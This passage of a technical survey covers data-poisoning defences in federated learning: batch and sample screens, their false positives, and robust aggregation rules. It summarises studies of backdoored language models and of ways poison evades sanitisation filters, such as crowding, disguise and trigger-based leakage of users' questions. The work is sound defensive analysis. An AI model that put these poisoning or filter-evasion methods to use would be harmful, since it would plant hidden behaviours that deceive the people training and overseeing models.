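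The second step extends this from averages to single samples. Let μ_c be the average for a clean group, μ_p the average for the poison, and σ the standard deviation, which the theorem assumes is the same for both. It also assumes that the two probabilities are independent. If

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a random clean sample has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability greater than 1 − ε. In the example, a guarantee of 90% requires σ to be at most about 0.03. The model's confidence would have to be nearly the same on every member of the minority group, which seems unlikely in practice.

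A method that selects high-loss samples to help minorities will therefore select the poison first. But the theorem doesn't show that a poison filter must remove minorities. If poison really has the higher loss, a filter could set its threshold between the two groups. This approach failed in experiments by Yang and colleagues, where dropping the highest-loss samples removed more clean data than EPIc did and still left effective poison behind.

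The theorem does give a reason not to compensate for the minority samples a filter removes by giving extra weight to those that remain. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, which trains one model, finds the samples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset with many copies of them. On CelebA with 1% backdoor poison, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the team kept the poison out of the copied samples. They then used EPIc to remove suspected poison from the samples to be copied. On Waterbirds, getting attack success below 1% this way lowered accuracy on the worst group by more than 35 percentage points.

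### The same problem in federated defences

An appendix to *Like Oil and Water* tests defences that run on the server and never see individual samples. A tenth of the federation's 100 clients trained in each round. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was with each defence than with ordinary averaging.

| Defence | Loss on worst group | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each parameter | 23.7 | −0.2 |
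| Trimmed mean | 45.7 | 10.6 |
| SparseFed, without momentum | 45.4 | 11.0 |
| SparseFed, with momentum | 42.7 | 19.0 |
| SparseFed, with momentum, minorities on few clients | 55.1 | 12.3 |

The trimmed mean ignored the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter. SparseFed applied only the largest changes, updating fewer than 5% of the parameters. In the last row, only a tenth of the clients held any samples from the under-represented groups.

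The SparseFed results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of more than 20 points on the worst group, so the differences between its three rows mean little. The median shows the harm most clearly. Compared with ordinary averaging, it raised overall accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on the worst group by almost 24 points. The server's defences may therefore harm rare samples as much as a client's screen does.

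### Small clients and rare classes

A loss that is negligible for a large dataset can matter to a small one. If a client has 200 samples in ten batches of 20, discarding one batch removes a tenth of its data. With both stages, the client would lose about two clean samples on average, but if both came from a class with five samples, the model would have only three left to learn that class from.

How scans are grouped into batches changes the risk of losing clean data. Suppose a hospital has 12 scans of a rare disease, and the sample test wrongly flags 80% of them because they look different from the other scans. If scans were batched at random, at the rates in the running example, the hospital would lose about two of the 12. If it grouped scans by diagnosis, all 12 would share a batch. The hospital would then usually lose none, but one false alarm at the batch stage could make it lose nine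 or ten.

The damage can spread beyond the client. If only one hospital has scans of the disease, no other client's data can replace what it discards. And if the server weights clients by dataset size, as in Wehbi and colleagues' experiments, a client that discards a fifth of its data also loses about a fifth of its influence on the shared model.

### Making the screen throw away good data

An attacker who wants to make the model worse may not need to get any poison past the screen. Causing the client to discard clean data could be enough.

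If the client removes whole batches, an attacker who places one blatantly poisoned sample in an otherwise clean batch of 20 can make the client throw away 19 good samples. With the second stage, those 19 go through a test with a 5% false positive rate, so the client loses only about one of them, which is barely worth the attacker's effort of supplying the poison.

But the attacker can also interfere with the sample test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies attackers who try to get poison past such tests. The defender receives the clean and poisoned data already mixed, so any detector that learns what is normal from this mixture learns partly from the attacker's samples. An attacker could instead use that influence to make clean samples look abnormal.

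In the toy batch, two adjacent label flips were enough to make the nearest-neighbour rule relabel three clean samples. An attacker can exploit clustering filters in the same way if the attacker's images outnumber the genuine ones in a class.

The attacker could aim this at a particular group. Poison that resembles a minority dialect or a rare disease might lead a filter to remove the genuine examples too. Filters already tend to remove examples from such groups, so the attacker may not need to add much poison. A client should treat a sudden rise in discards as a possible attack, even if the remaining data looks clean.

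### Choosing thresholds

The most direct way to lose less clean data is to make the sample test flag fewer samples. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, reducing the test's false positive rate from 5% to 2% would keep about 61 more clean samples in the running example and let through about nine more poisoned ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on the attack, since nine samples with a trigger might matter even though nine mislabelled samples among 10,000 hardly would.

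The client should choose the two thresholds together, because the overall result depends on both. Fanshawe and colleagues describe how to search for thresholds that meet a target for a whole sequence of tests. The search requires knowing how the second test performs on cases that failed the first, so the builder would have to measure both stages on the same poisoned examples.

A single sample threshold can flag too many clean samples in a class that naturally varies more than others. With a separate threshold for each class, the client can aim to flag the same share of clean samples in each, but setting these thresholds requires trusted samples from every class. A client without them could instead limit the share of any class that the screen may remove, though an attacker can exploit such a limit. If a class has 900 clean and 100 poisoned samples and the limit is 5%, the screen can remove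 at most 50 samples, so at least 50 poisoned ones will remain.

Thresholds for each class don't protect a minority inside a class. In CelebA, blond men are about 6% of the blond class, so the screen could remove all of them without raising that class's losses much. The client would need to know who belongs to which group, and privacy rules or cost often prevent this. For filters that compare samples with a clean reference set, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing that set between groups, but warn that enough verified minority samples may be hard to collect.

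Thresholds can also differ between clients, as suggested earlier for the batch test. A client whose clean data is unusual would then lose less of it, as long as most of the client's data is clean.

### Keeping suspects without trusting them

A client can quarantine suspect samples and use them later in a limited way instead of deleting them. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes the labels from suspect images but still trains on the images. A model trained on the trusted part of the data predicts new labels for these images.

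If that model has learned part of the backdoor, it may give triggered images the attacker's label again. The team therefore trains a second network only on the suspect images so that it learns the trigger well, then subtracts its predictions from the new labels. This weakens the attacker's label on triggered images and has little effect on the correct labels of clean ones.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and a simple patch as the trigger, the model reached 94.4% accuracy with no defence, and the attack always succeeded. Removing the suspected examples lowered accuracy to 92.3% and attack success to 0.4%. Adding them back with new labels raised accuracy to 93.9% and attack success to 1.2%. Subtracting the second network's predictions then reduced attack success to 0.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

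Quarantine therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy at little risk. But this method filters during training and needs two networks, which is a heavy load for a small client. A staged screen could pick out the suspect examples before training, but nobody has shown that the rest of the method works as well with a much smaller set of suspects chosen this way.

Down-weighting is simpler. The client trains on suspect samples but gives each one less weight, say a fifth of an ordinary sample's. In the running example, this would restore the equivalent of 20 of the 102 lost clean samples, but also 17 of the 86 poisoned ones. Down-weighting works poorly when nearly half the suspects are poison, as they are here. It makes more sense when precision is low and the likely attack is label flipping, where a little remaining poison does limited damage.

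### Checking what the screen discards

A client can estimate the screen's precision by having a person examine a random selection of the discarded samples. The screen in the running example discards about 188, and checking 50 of them would give the precision to within about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence. As with checking a reference set by hand, this works much better for changed labels than for clean-label poison.

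Before anyone inspects individual samples, the client can compare the share of data removed from each class and each source. If the screen removed 1% of the data overall but 40% of one class, that class contains either an attack or a group of clean samples that the test wrongly flags. The test can't distinguish the two, so a person should inspect the discarded samples. For a rare class, every discarded sample is worth checking, since a random selection from all the discarded data might include none from that class.

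An audit of discards measures precision but not sensitivity, because it includes none of the poison that the screen missed. Fanshawe and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where accuracy estimates are generally biased if they ignore that only some patients went on to the later test. To measure sensitivity, the client would also have to check samples that it kept, which takes much more work. In the running example, the kept data contains about 15 poisoned samples among 9,812, so someone who checked 100 at random would find none of them about 86% of the time.

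## Poison that passes the screen

A batch test has to detect one or two poisoned samples among many clean ones. The running example assumed that it succeeds 95% of the time, but a short calculation gives a much lower rate for a test that relies on an average.

### How a batch hides a poisoned sample

Suppose a test gives every sample a suspicion score. Clean scores have a standard deviation of σ, poisoned scores are higher by δ on average with the same spread, and the client judges each batch by the mean score of its b samples. The mean of b clean scores has a standard deviation of σ/√b, known as its standard error. If k of the samples are poisoned, the mean rises by kδ/b. Measured in standard errors, the rise is

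(kδ/b) ÷ (σ/√b) = kδ/(σ√b)

If δ = 3σ, which is a large shift, a test of single samples that wrongly flags 5% of clean data would catch 91% of the poison, about as much as the sample test in the running example. But in a batch of 20, one poisoned sample moves the mean by only 0.67 standard errors, while five move it by 3.35.

If scores follow bell curves and the client accepts a 5% false positive rate, it flags any batch whose mean score is at least 1.64 standard errors above the mean for clean data. At that threshold, it flags 96% of batches with five poisoned samples but only 17% of those with one. To flag 95% of batches with one poisoned sample, the poison would have to shift that sample's score by nearly 15σ.

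In the running example, most poisoned samples are alone in their batch, so the mean-based test would send about 21 of the 100 to the second stage, instead of 95. If the sample test caught 90% of those, the whole screen would remove 19 poisoned samples and leave 81.

The screen would also look more efficient, because the client would flag about 37 batches instead of 107 and run roughly 750 sample tests instead of 2,140. A light workload at the second stage may mean that the first stage isn't working.

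The formula also implies that poison is harder to detect in large batches, which reduces the saving they offer. One poisoned sample moves the mean by 1.34 standard errors in a batch of 5 but only 0.30 in a batch of 100. The client would flag 9% of such batches of 100, hardly more than the share of clean batches it flags by mistake. The halving search described earlier needed at most 900 error-free tests, but it started with batches of 100, so with this test it would usually pass the poison at the first step.

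As with nearest-neighbour error, larger batches help when poison is common. At a poisoning rate p, the average rise is p√b × δ/σ standard errors. At a rate of 1%, though, the client would need batches of about 12,000 samples to flag 95% of those batches, and it has only 10,000.

### Alternatives to the mean

The highest score in a batch is less affected by dilution, since adding clean samples doesn't lower it. But the client must raise its threshold as batches grow, because a larger clean batch is more likely to contain one high score by chance. A tail count is a compromise in which the client counts the samples that score above a cut-off and flags the batch if there are at least two.

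The table compares the three for batches of 20 and δ = 3σ, with thresholds that flag 5% of clean batches. The last column shows how that 5% changes if one clean sample in a hundred scores as high as the poison typically does.

| Batch statistic | Flagged with one poisoned sample | Flagged with two | Scattered poison sent on (of 100) | Clean batches flagged if 1% of clean samples are odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
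| Mean | 17% | 38% | 21 | 7% |
| At least two scores above 2.1σ | 25% | 75% | 34 | 9% |
| Highest score, above 2.8σ | 60% | 83% | 64 | 15% |

The highest score is clearly the best of these at finding a lone poisoned sample, but clean oddities affect it most.

A more basic objection to all three is that they require a score for every sample, and a client with those scores doesn't need batches. It could send every sample above the 5% cut-off straight to the second stage, which would receive 91 poisoned samples and 495 clean ones. If the client instead flagged whole batches by their highest score, the second stage would receive 64 poisoned samples and nearly 1,500 clean ones.

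Grouping is therefore worthwhile only if it saves work, as it did for Liang and Zou, or if the test only works on a whole batch, as complexity measures do. But many complexity measures are also averages. A batch's nearest-neighbour error, for example, is the mean of 20 yes-or-no results, which helps explain why the earlier test based on it missed most batches with one flipped label.

### When a few hundred samples are enough

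How much these misses matter depends on how much poison an attack needs. People usually state that amount as a share of the data, which suggests that a large dataset is safer because it dilutes the poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also had runs with half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained three models for each combination. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

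The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned samples, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples made little difference.

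The useful measure of a screen is then the number of poisoned samples that get through. If an attack needs 250 to get through and the screen catches a share s of them, the attacker has to supply about 250/(1 − s). At the rates first assumed in the running example, where both stages together catch 86%, that is about 1,800 samples. With the mean-based batch test it is about 310, only about 60 more than the attacker would need with no screen.

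A fixed number of poisoned samples is also harder to find in a larger dataset. If a client has a million samples and 250 are poisoned, the screen would discard about 2,700 clean samples to catch 214 poisoned ones, even at the more generous error rates. Its precision would be 7%, compared with 46% in the running example. In federated learning, the 250 could be spread over 25 clients, ten on each. Souly and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and averaging separately trained models may change how many samples an attack needs.

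### What later work adds to the fixed number

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, which the team measured immediately after the first stage of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, set a harder task. A model that operates a computer through typed commands had to run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, and still do so after several later stages of training on clean data.

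With 0.1% poison in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20% of test tasks, counting a task if the model ran it in any of 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005%, the rate was 1.4%. Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiments therefore produced only a weak backdoor. It was not harmless, though, because the model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The 1.4% figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison had a rate of 0.8%.

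The two results are compatible. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so their experiment doesn't test whether dilution matters. They found that larger models were more vulnerable at the same poisoning rate, and concluded that a filter would need near-perfect recall.

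Mixing poisoned data with clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

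Their explanation is that the poison on its own leaves two possible causes for the German, the task and the name, because they always occur together. Training then tends to link it to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists rule out the task and leave the name. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give a strength of 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned samples, the same clean data gives 0.06. No amount of clean data makes up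 for too little poison, because the term c/n_p stays the same.

The experiments are consistent with this. With 100,000 clean number lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean lists with unrelated instructions removed the effect. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues offer the formula as a hypothesis, and their language-model results come from fine-tuning two fairly small models.

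This is a problem for the second stage of a screen, where a client might train a trial model on only the flagged samples to see whether it misbehaves. In this case the trial model would have behaved normally, and if the client had then returned the samples to its clean data, it would have created the backdoor. Any such trial should mix the flagged samples with clean data of the same kind.

### Poison made to look ordinary

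The discussion so far assumes that the attacker makes no effort to avoid the screen. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* showed in 2018 how much that assumption matters. The researchers tested five filters, which removed samples that were far from the centre of their class, far from their neighbours, badly fitted by a trained model, or unusual by either of two related measures. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. With the filters in place, adding 3% poison raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

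The method included placing the poisoned samples close together, so that each looked normal to a filter that checks for near neighbours. The team also found that poison need not have a high loss. The classifiers were simple linear ones, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, so the figures are close to a worst case.

Random batches might partly undo this kind of crowding. At a 3% poisoning rate, more than half of the poisoned samples would have no other poisoned sample in their batch of 20. But comparing flagged samples with the whole dataset, as recommended in an earlier section, would leave the crowding in place. A client could run both comparisons, though this would produce more false alarms.

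Modern text filters do no better against poison that reads like normal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies companies that fine-tune language models on examples contributed by users. The attacker wants the fine-tuned model to reveal other users' questions. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, one model reproduced 8.8% of the other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4% without poison. The effect was similar for different amounts of clean data, which is more evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

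The pair tested filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples. They applied three anomaly detectors to the questions, the answers and both together, and asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. One detector applied to the answers performed best, with a precision of 36.9%, a sensitivity of 38.8% and an F1 score of 0.378. Five of the ten filters found no poison. The anomaly detectors also had an advantage, because the pair set them to flag 2% of the examples, the true poisoning rate, which a real client would not know.

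The best detector would miss about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, and in some of the tests 50 were enough for a strong attack. The detector would be even weaker if the client used it to test whole batches. If scores are normally distributed, its error rates imply that poisoned examples score about 1.9 standard deviations away from clean ones on average. One poisoned example in a batch of 20 would then shift the batch's mean score by 0.43 standard errors, and the client would flag only 11% of such batches.

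These examples pass because each is a well-written question and answer on the right subject. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) went further and trained language models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for the secret response would have found nothing. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

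### Poison disguised as prediction error

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines a case similar to a federated client that keeps collecting data. A robot plans with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The owner regularly fine-tunes the network on the robot's recordings. The attacker alters the recorded outcomes of at most 10% of 5,000 actions and keeps most of the changes about the size of the network's ordinary prediction errors.

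A detector that ran before training added up these errors along each recording. On a simulated pushing task, it did fairly well against a cruder version of the attack, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random poisoned case above a random clean one) of 0.864. Against the disguised version, its AUC was 0.509 on the pushing task and 0.520 on a simulated walking task, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives.

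Disguising the poison weakened the attack, however. In the main experiments, the attack reduced the robot's score by 8% on the pushing task and 11% on the walking task. On the pushing task, random changes of a similar size did more damage on average than the optimised ones. The attack did better elsewhere, cutting a simulated running dog's score by a quarter. The attacker also knew the network and its exact starting parameters, and nobody had adapted the detector to the attack.

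One defence, TRIM, increased the damage from the poison on the walking task. TRIM repeatedly drops the samples that fit worst during training, and in this test it discarded a fifth of the data. The researchers suspect that the poison caused TRIM to drop clean samples, which is a version of the attack on clean data described in the previous section.

When the number of poisoned samples stayed the same, a larger set of clean recordings weakened the attack but didn't stop it. More clean data gave no such protection in the gibberish experiments. A client can't assume that either result will hold for a new kind of data or a new attack.

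### Finding out whether a screen is failing

None of these misses would be obvious from the screen's output. The most direct check is to plant poison in a copy of the data. The client inserts test samples into the copy, records their positions, runs the screen and counts how many samples the screen catches. Before training, the client must delete the copy, or at least every planted sample.

Twenty planted samples are enough to tell a screen that catches 86% of poison from one that catches 19%. The first will catch at least 14 of the 20 about 98% of the time, and the second will almost never catch more than eight. The client should scatter the samples as it expects an attacker to, because putting all 20 in one batch would make the batch test look far better than it is. It should also record which stage missed each sample, since a missed batch and a missed sample need different fixes.

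Testing with planted poison measures only how well the detector catches poison of the same kind. On the pushing task, a robot's owner who planted the crude version would have concluded that the detector worked. The test set should therefore include disguised samples and attacks that the builder didn't use to train the detector. The builder can then retrain the detector on those that get through, as Wang and colleagues propose for new attacks.

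The client can also track how many batches it flags over time. With the mean-based test, a client with clean data would flag about 25 of its 500 batches, with a standard deviation of about five. With the 100 scattered poisoned samples, it would flag about 37, which is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. That is enough to justify a closer look, even though the screen misses most of the poisoned samples.

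But the comparison depends on knowing the false positive rate. If the true rate is 7.5% instead of 5%, a clean client will also flag about 37 batches, and a change in the data unrelated to poisoning can push the rate up. A small fixed number of poisoned samples won't show in a large dataset. In the example with a million samples, the client would expect 2,500 false alarms, give or take 49, and the 250 poisoned samples would add only about 29. If the client keeps recalculating the baseline from recent data, an attacker could also shift it by adding poison slowly.

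The last check is on the trained model, where ordinary accuracy is of little use for detecting poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Bouaziz and colleagues also found no significant difference on their benchmarks.

Testing for the hidden behaviour is difficult without the trigger, though a similar prompt sometimes reveals it. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned model gave harmful answers 15.7% of the time under the exact instruction used as the trigger, 9.5% under a similar instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their triggers mostly left the model's behaviour unchanged, so a search with approximate triggers can easily miss the hidden behaviour.

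A client can test the screen by planting poison whose trigger it knows. It can plant a harmless backdoor, run the screen, train a disposable model on the remaining data and check whether the backdoor works, though few small clients could afford to do this often.

*Winter Soldier* offers a way to judge the outcome. Its method was designed to let dataset owners prove that someone trained a model on their data, but the same statistics apply here. The tester chooses a secret response of random tokens and counts how many of them appear among the model's ℓ most likely predictions at their positions. If the model never saw the poison, each token has an ℓ/V chance of appearing there, where V is the vocabulary size. With the top 20 predictions and a vocabulary of about 50,000, that chance is about 1 in 2,500. For a 20-token response, the probability that three or more tokens appear by chance is less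 than one in ten million.

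## How robust aggregation deals with the same poison

If poisoned samples get past a client's screen, their effect reaches the server in a model update, mixed with the effects of the client's clean data. The server can't remove the samples, but it can limit how far any one update moves the global model. Robust aggregation rules do this by combining client updates so that a few extreme ones have little influence.

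Much of the work on robust aggregation began with Byzantine clients, which may send the server anything. A client that trains as instructed on poisoned data is a milder problem, but some robust rules handle it worse than plain averaging does.

### Four ways to combine updates

An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −5 for one parameter, and the last client's data is heavily poisoned. The mean is −0.2, so that client has reversed the direction of the change.

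For the *coordinate-wise median*, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and keeps the middle one, here 1.0. For the *trimmed mean*, it discards the lowest and highest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops −5 and 1.1, and the other three average about 0.97. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) formally defines both rules and describes them as simple and fast to compute.

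With *Krum*, the server keeps one client's whole update and throws away the rest. If it expects at most f bad clients out of n, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. In the example, f = 1, so each total covers two neighbours. The total is 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and 70.81 for −5, so the server uses 1.0.

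*FLTrust* requires the server to have a small clean dataset. In every round, the server trains on this data to produce its own update, g₀. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score

Sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the scores as weights. With only one parameter, the cosine is either 1 or −1. If the server's own update is 1.0, the first four clients get a score of 1, the client that sent −5 gets 0, and the result is 1.0.

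Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare 17 defences of this general kind in *SoK*. The table gives their figures for the four rules, where d is the number of parameters.

| Rule | Limit on bad clients | Growth of the server's work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2f + 1 < n | dn |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 < n | dn log n |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | dn² |
| FLTrust | None, but the server needs clean data | dn, plus training on the clean data |

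For a model with 10 million parameters and 20 clients, the server must process 200 million numbers to compute the median. Under Krum, it must compare 190 pairs of updates, or 1.9 billion pairs of numbers. With 1,000 clients, the median involves 10 billion numbers and Krum about 5 trillion pairs. The server repeats this work in every round.

The limits on bad clients apply to the clients in each round. With five clients per round, both formulas allow only one bad client. Tolpegin and colleagues' default set-up had five malicious clients out of 50, so a random choice of five would include at least two malicious ones in about 7% of rounds, or roughly 14 of their 200.

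More clients can't remove all of the damage. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error with the trimmed mean is

α/√s + 1/√(sn)

where α is the share of bad clients and s is the number of samples on each client. The median has an extra term of 1/s but needs weaker assumptions. Adding clients reduces only the second term. With 200 samples per client and a tenth of the clients bad, the first term is about 0.007 whether the federation has 50 clients or 5,000.

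Model size can also matter. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if we know only that the spread of the gradients is limited, the error of either rule can be √d times the lowest achievable, where d is the number of parameters. In the worst case, that is a factor of about 3,200 for a model with 10 million parameters.

Clients also have to trust the server to apply the rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* explains that a server could prove cryptographically that it did, but that the median and Krum take a lot of computation to prove because they involve sorting or choices that depend on the data. The server also has to compare individual updates, which makes these rules hard to combine with secure aggregation, a technique that reveals only the updates' total. A client-side screen doesn't interfere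 with secure aggregation, since the client still sends an ordinary update.

### When an honest client is the outlier

Now suppose all five clients are honest and send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The last client has different data, perhaps the only scans of a rare disease. The mean is 1.0, which gives that client's data its proper share of influence. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, so that client's data has no influence on this parameter.

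This is a false positive at the level of clients. When a screen wrongly flags a sample, the client loses that sample, but here the federation loses a client's whole contribution to the parameter in every round with the same pattern. This is consistent with the earlier experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, in which the median harmed under-represented groups.

FLTrust can avoid the mistake if the server's clean data is varied enough. Suppose a model has two parameters, four clients send (1, 0) and a fifth sends (0, 5). If the server has no data like the fifth client's, its own update might be (1, 0), and the fifth update gets a score of zero because it is at right angles to the server's. If the server has both kinds of data, its update might be (1, 1), and all five clients get a score of 0.71. After rescaling, the combined update is about (1.13, 0.28). The fifth client has some influence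 on it, though less than it has on the plain mean of (0.8, 1.0).

Such a dataset may be hard to get. *FedFG* (2026) argues that defences which validate updates often need extra data or a global model that is still free of poison. It adds that these defences may therefore conflict with the privacy rules of federated learning, or fail if the attack starts in the first rounds. *GShield* (2025) similarly criticises distance-based rules for assuming that clients behave fairly alike.

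In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against label flipping. They used 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and two sets of small images, one of clothing and one of animals and vehicles. They found that the attacks were harder to defend against when the data was non-IID, meaning that its distribution differed from client to client.

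They also varied the training batch size (the number of samples used in each training step, not the size of a screening batch) from 16 to 1,024. Training batch size affected the defences when clients sent a gradient after every step, but only moderately when they trained locally for longer. One likely reason is that gradients from small batches are noisy. Going from 16 samples to 1,024 reduces the random variation by a factor of eight, so honest clients' updates lie closer together. Longer local training would also average out some of the noise.

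Tian and colleagues ruled out data sanitization for federated learning because the server can't see the data. That objection doesn't apply to screening done on the client.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data split. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits, with clients taking several local training steps per round. Each figure is an average over seven attacks.

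| Rule | Accuracy, even split | Accuracy, uneven split | Attack success, even split | Attack success, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 85.0% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Median | 98.1% | 92.1% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Krum | 96.8% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| FLTrust | 97.9% | 91.9% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

Uneven data hurt Krum the most, lowering its accuracy by 10 percentage points and more than doubling attack success. The loss of accuracy was even clearer when clients sent one gradient at a time. On uneven data, Krum then reached 75.7% accuracy and the median 74.9%, compared with 94.7% for the plain mean, although the mean let more attacks succeed.

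FLTrust did best on uneven data, but in these tests the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which isn't guaranteed in practice. The trimmed mean did little against these attacks, possibly because a harmful update doesn't need to have an extreme value for any single parameter.

The averages don't measure data poisoning alone, because several of the seven attacks also tamper with training or enlarge the malicious update. Averaged over the defences, plain label flipping succeeded 27% of the time on the digits and 9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% and 74% for a simple backdoor.

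### One poisoned client, or a little poison everywhere

In the first example, one contaminated client sent −5 and three of the four rules returned exactly 1.0. The server didn't need to see any data or know what kind of poison it was. But if that client is honest and half its samples are clean, the server has also discarded what the clean half contributed. Screening the client's data before training could have removed the poison and kept most of the clean samples.

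Scattered poison is different because it shifts every client's update. Suppose the clean updates would have been 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a little poison on every client lowers each by 0.2. The server receives 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum all give 0.8. Nobody could tell from these five numbers that the answer should have been 1.0.

The median can even do worse than the mean. If poison lowers three updates to 0.5 and leaves two at 1.0, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 0.5. Robust aggregation tolerates a limited number of bad clients, and any client whose update is wrong counts as bad, however little poison it holds. An attacker with a fixed number of samples can therefore break the assumption of an honest majority by spreading them across more clients.

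FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's own, but this comparison is too coarse to catch a small change caused by poison. If poison turns a client's update from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.05), its cosine with a server update of (1, 0) is still 0.999, and the client keeps nearly all its weight. This fits the tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which server aggregation rules mostly failed against backdoors spread across many clients.

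Only a filter that examines the data can remove scattered poison, but the batch stage is also weakest against it. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 samples each, and 100 samples in total are poisoned. If one client holds them all, its random batches of 20 contain two on average. If the ten clients hold equal shares, most of the batches that contain any poison contain just one poisoned sample. The mean-based test from the previous section flagged 38% of batches with two poisoned samples and 17% of those with one. The screen may therefore miss scattered poison, and both defences work better when the poison is concentrated.

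The server's aggregation rule has an advantage against malicious clients because it doesn't need their cooperation. A screen needs some way to make the client run it, which the next section discusses.

### When the plain mean is more robust

Robust aggregation rules limit extreme updates, even when they come from honest data. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the rules too restrictive when the only poison is wrong labels.

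Suppose five honest clients send the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, whose mean is 1, and a sixth client with flipped labels sends −2. The mean of all six is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the honest mean. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, which is 1 away from the honest mean. The plain mean is closer than the median as long as the sixth update is between −5 and 7. If the sixth client sent −50, the mean would be −7.5 and the median would still be 0.

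The plain mean is a good choice only if something limits how bad an update can be. Label flipping has such a limit because the client still trains as instructed on real inputs, and for common classifiers the gradient's size is bounded whatever the labels are.

The theorem makes this precise. Let δ be the share of poisoned clients. Any fraction of their labels may be wrong, but they follow the training procedure exactly. Two distances matter:

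- ξ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much the clients' data differs.
- A is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much harm the poison can do.

The theorem also assumes that the honest clients' total loss is smooth and has a lower limit, and that the noise from random sampling is bounded.

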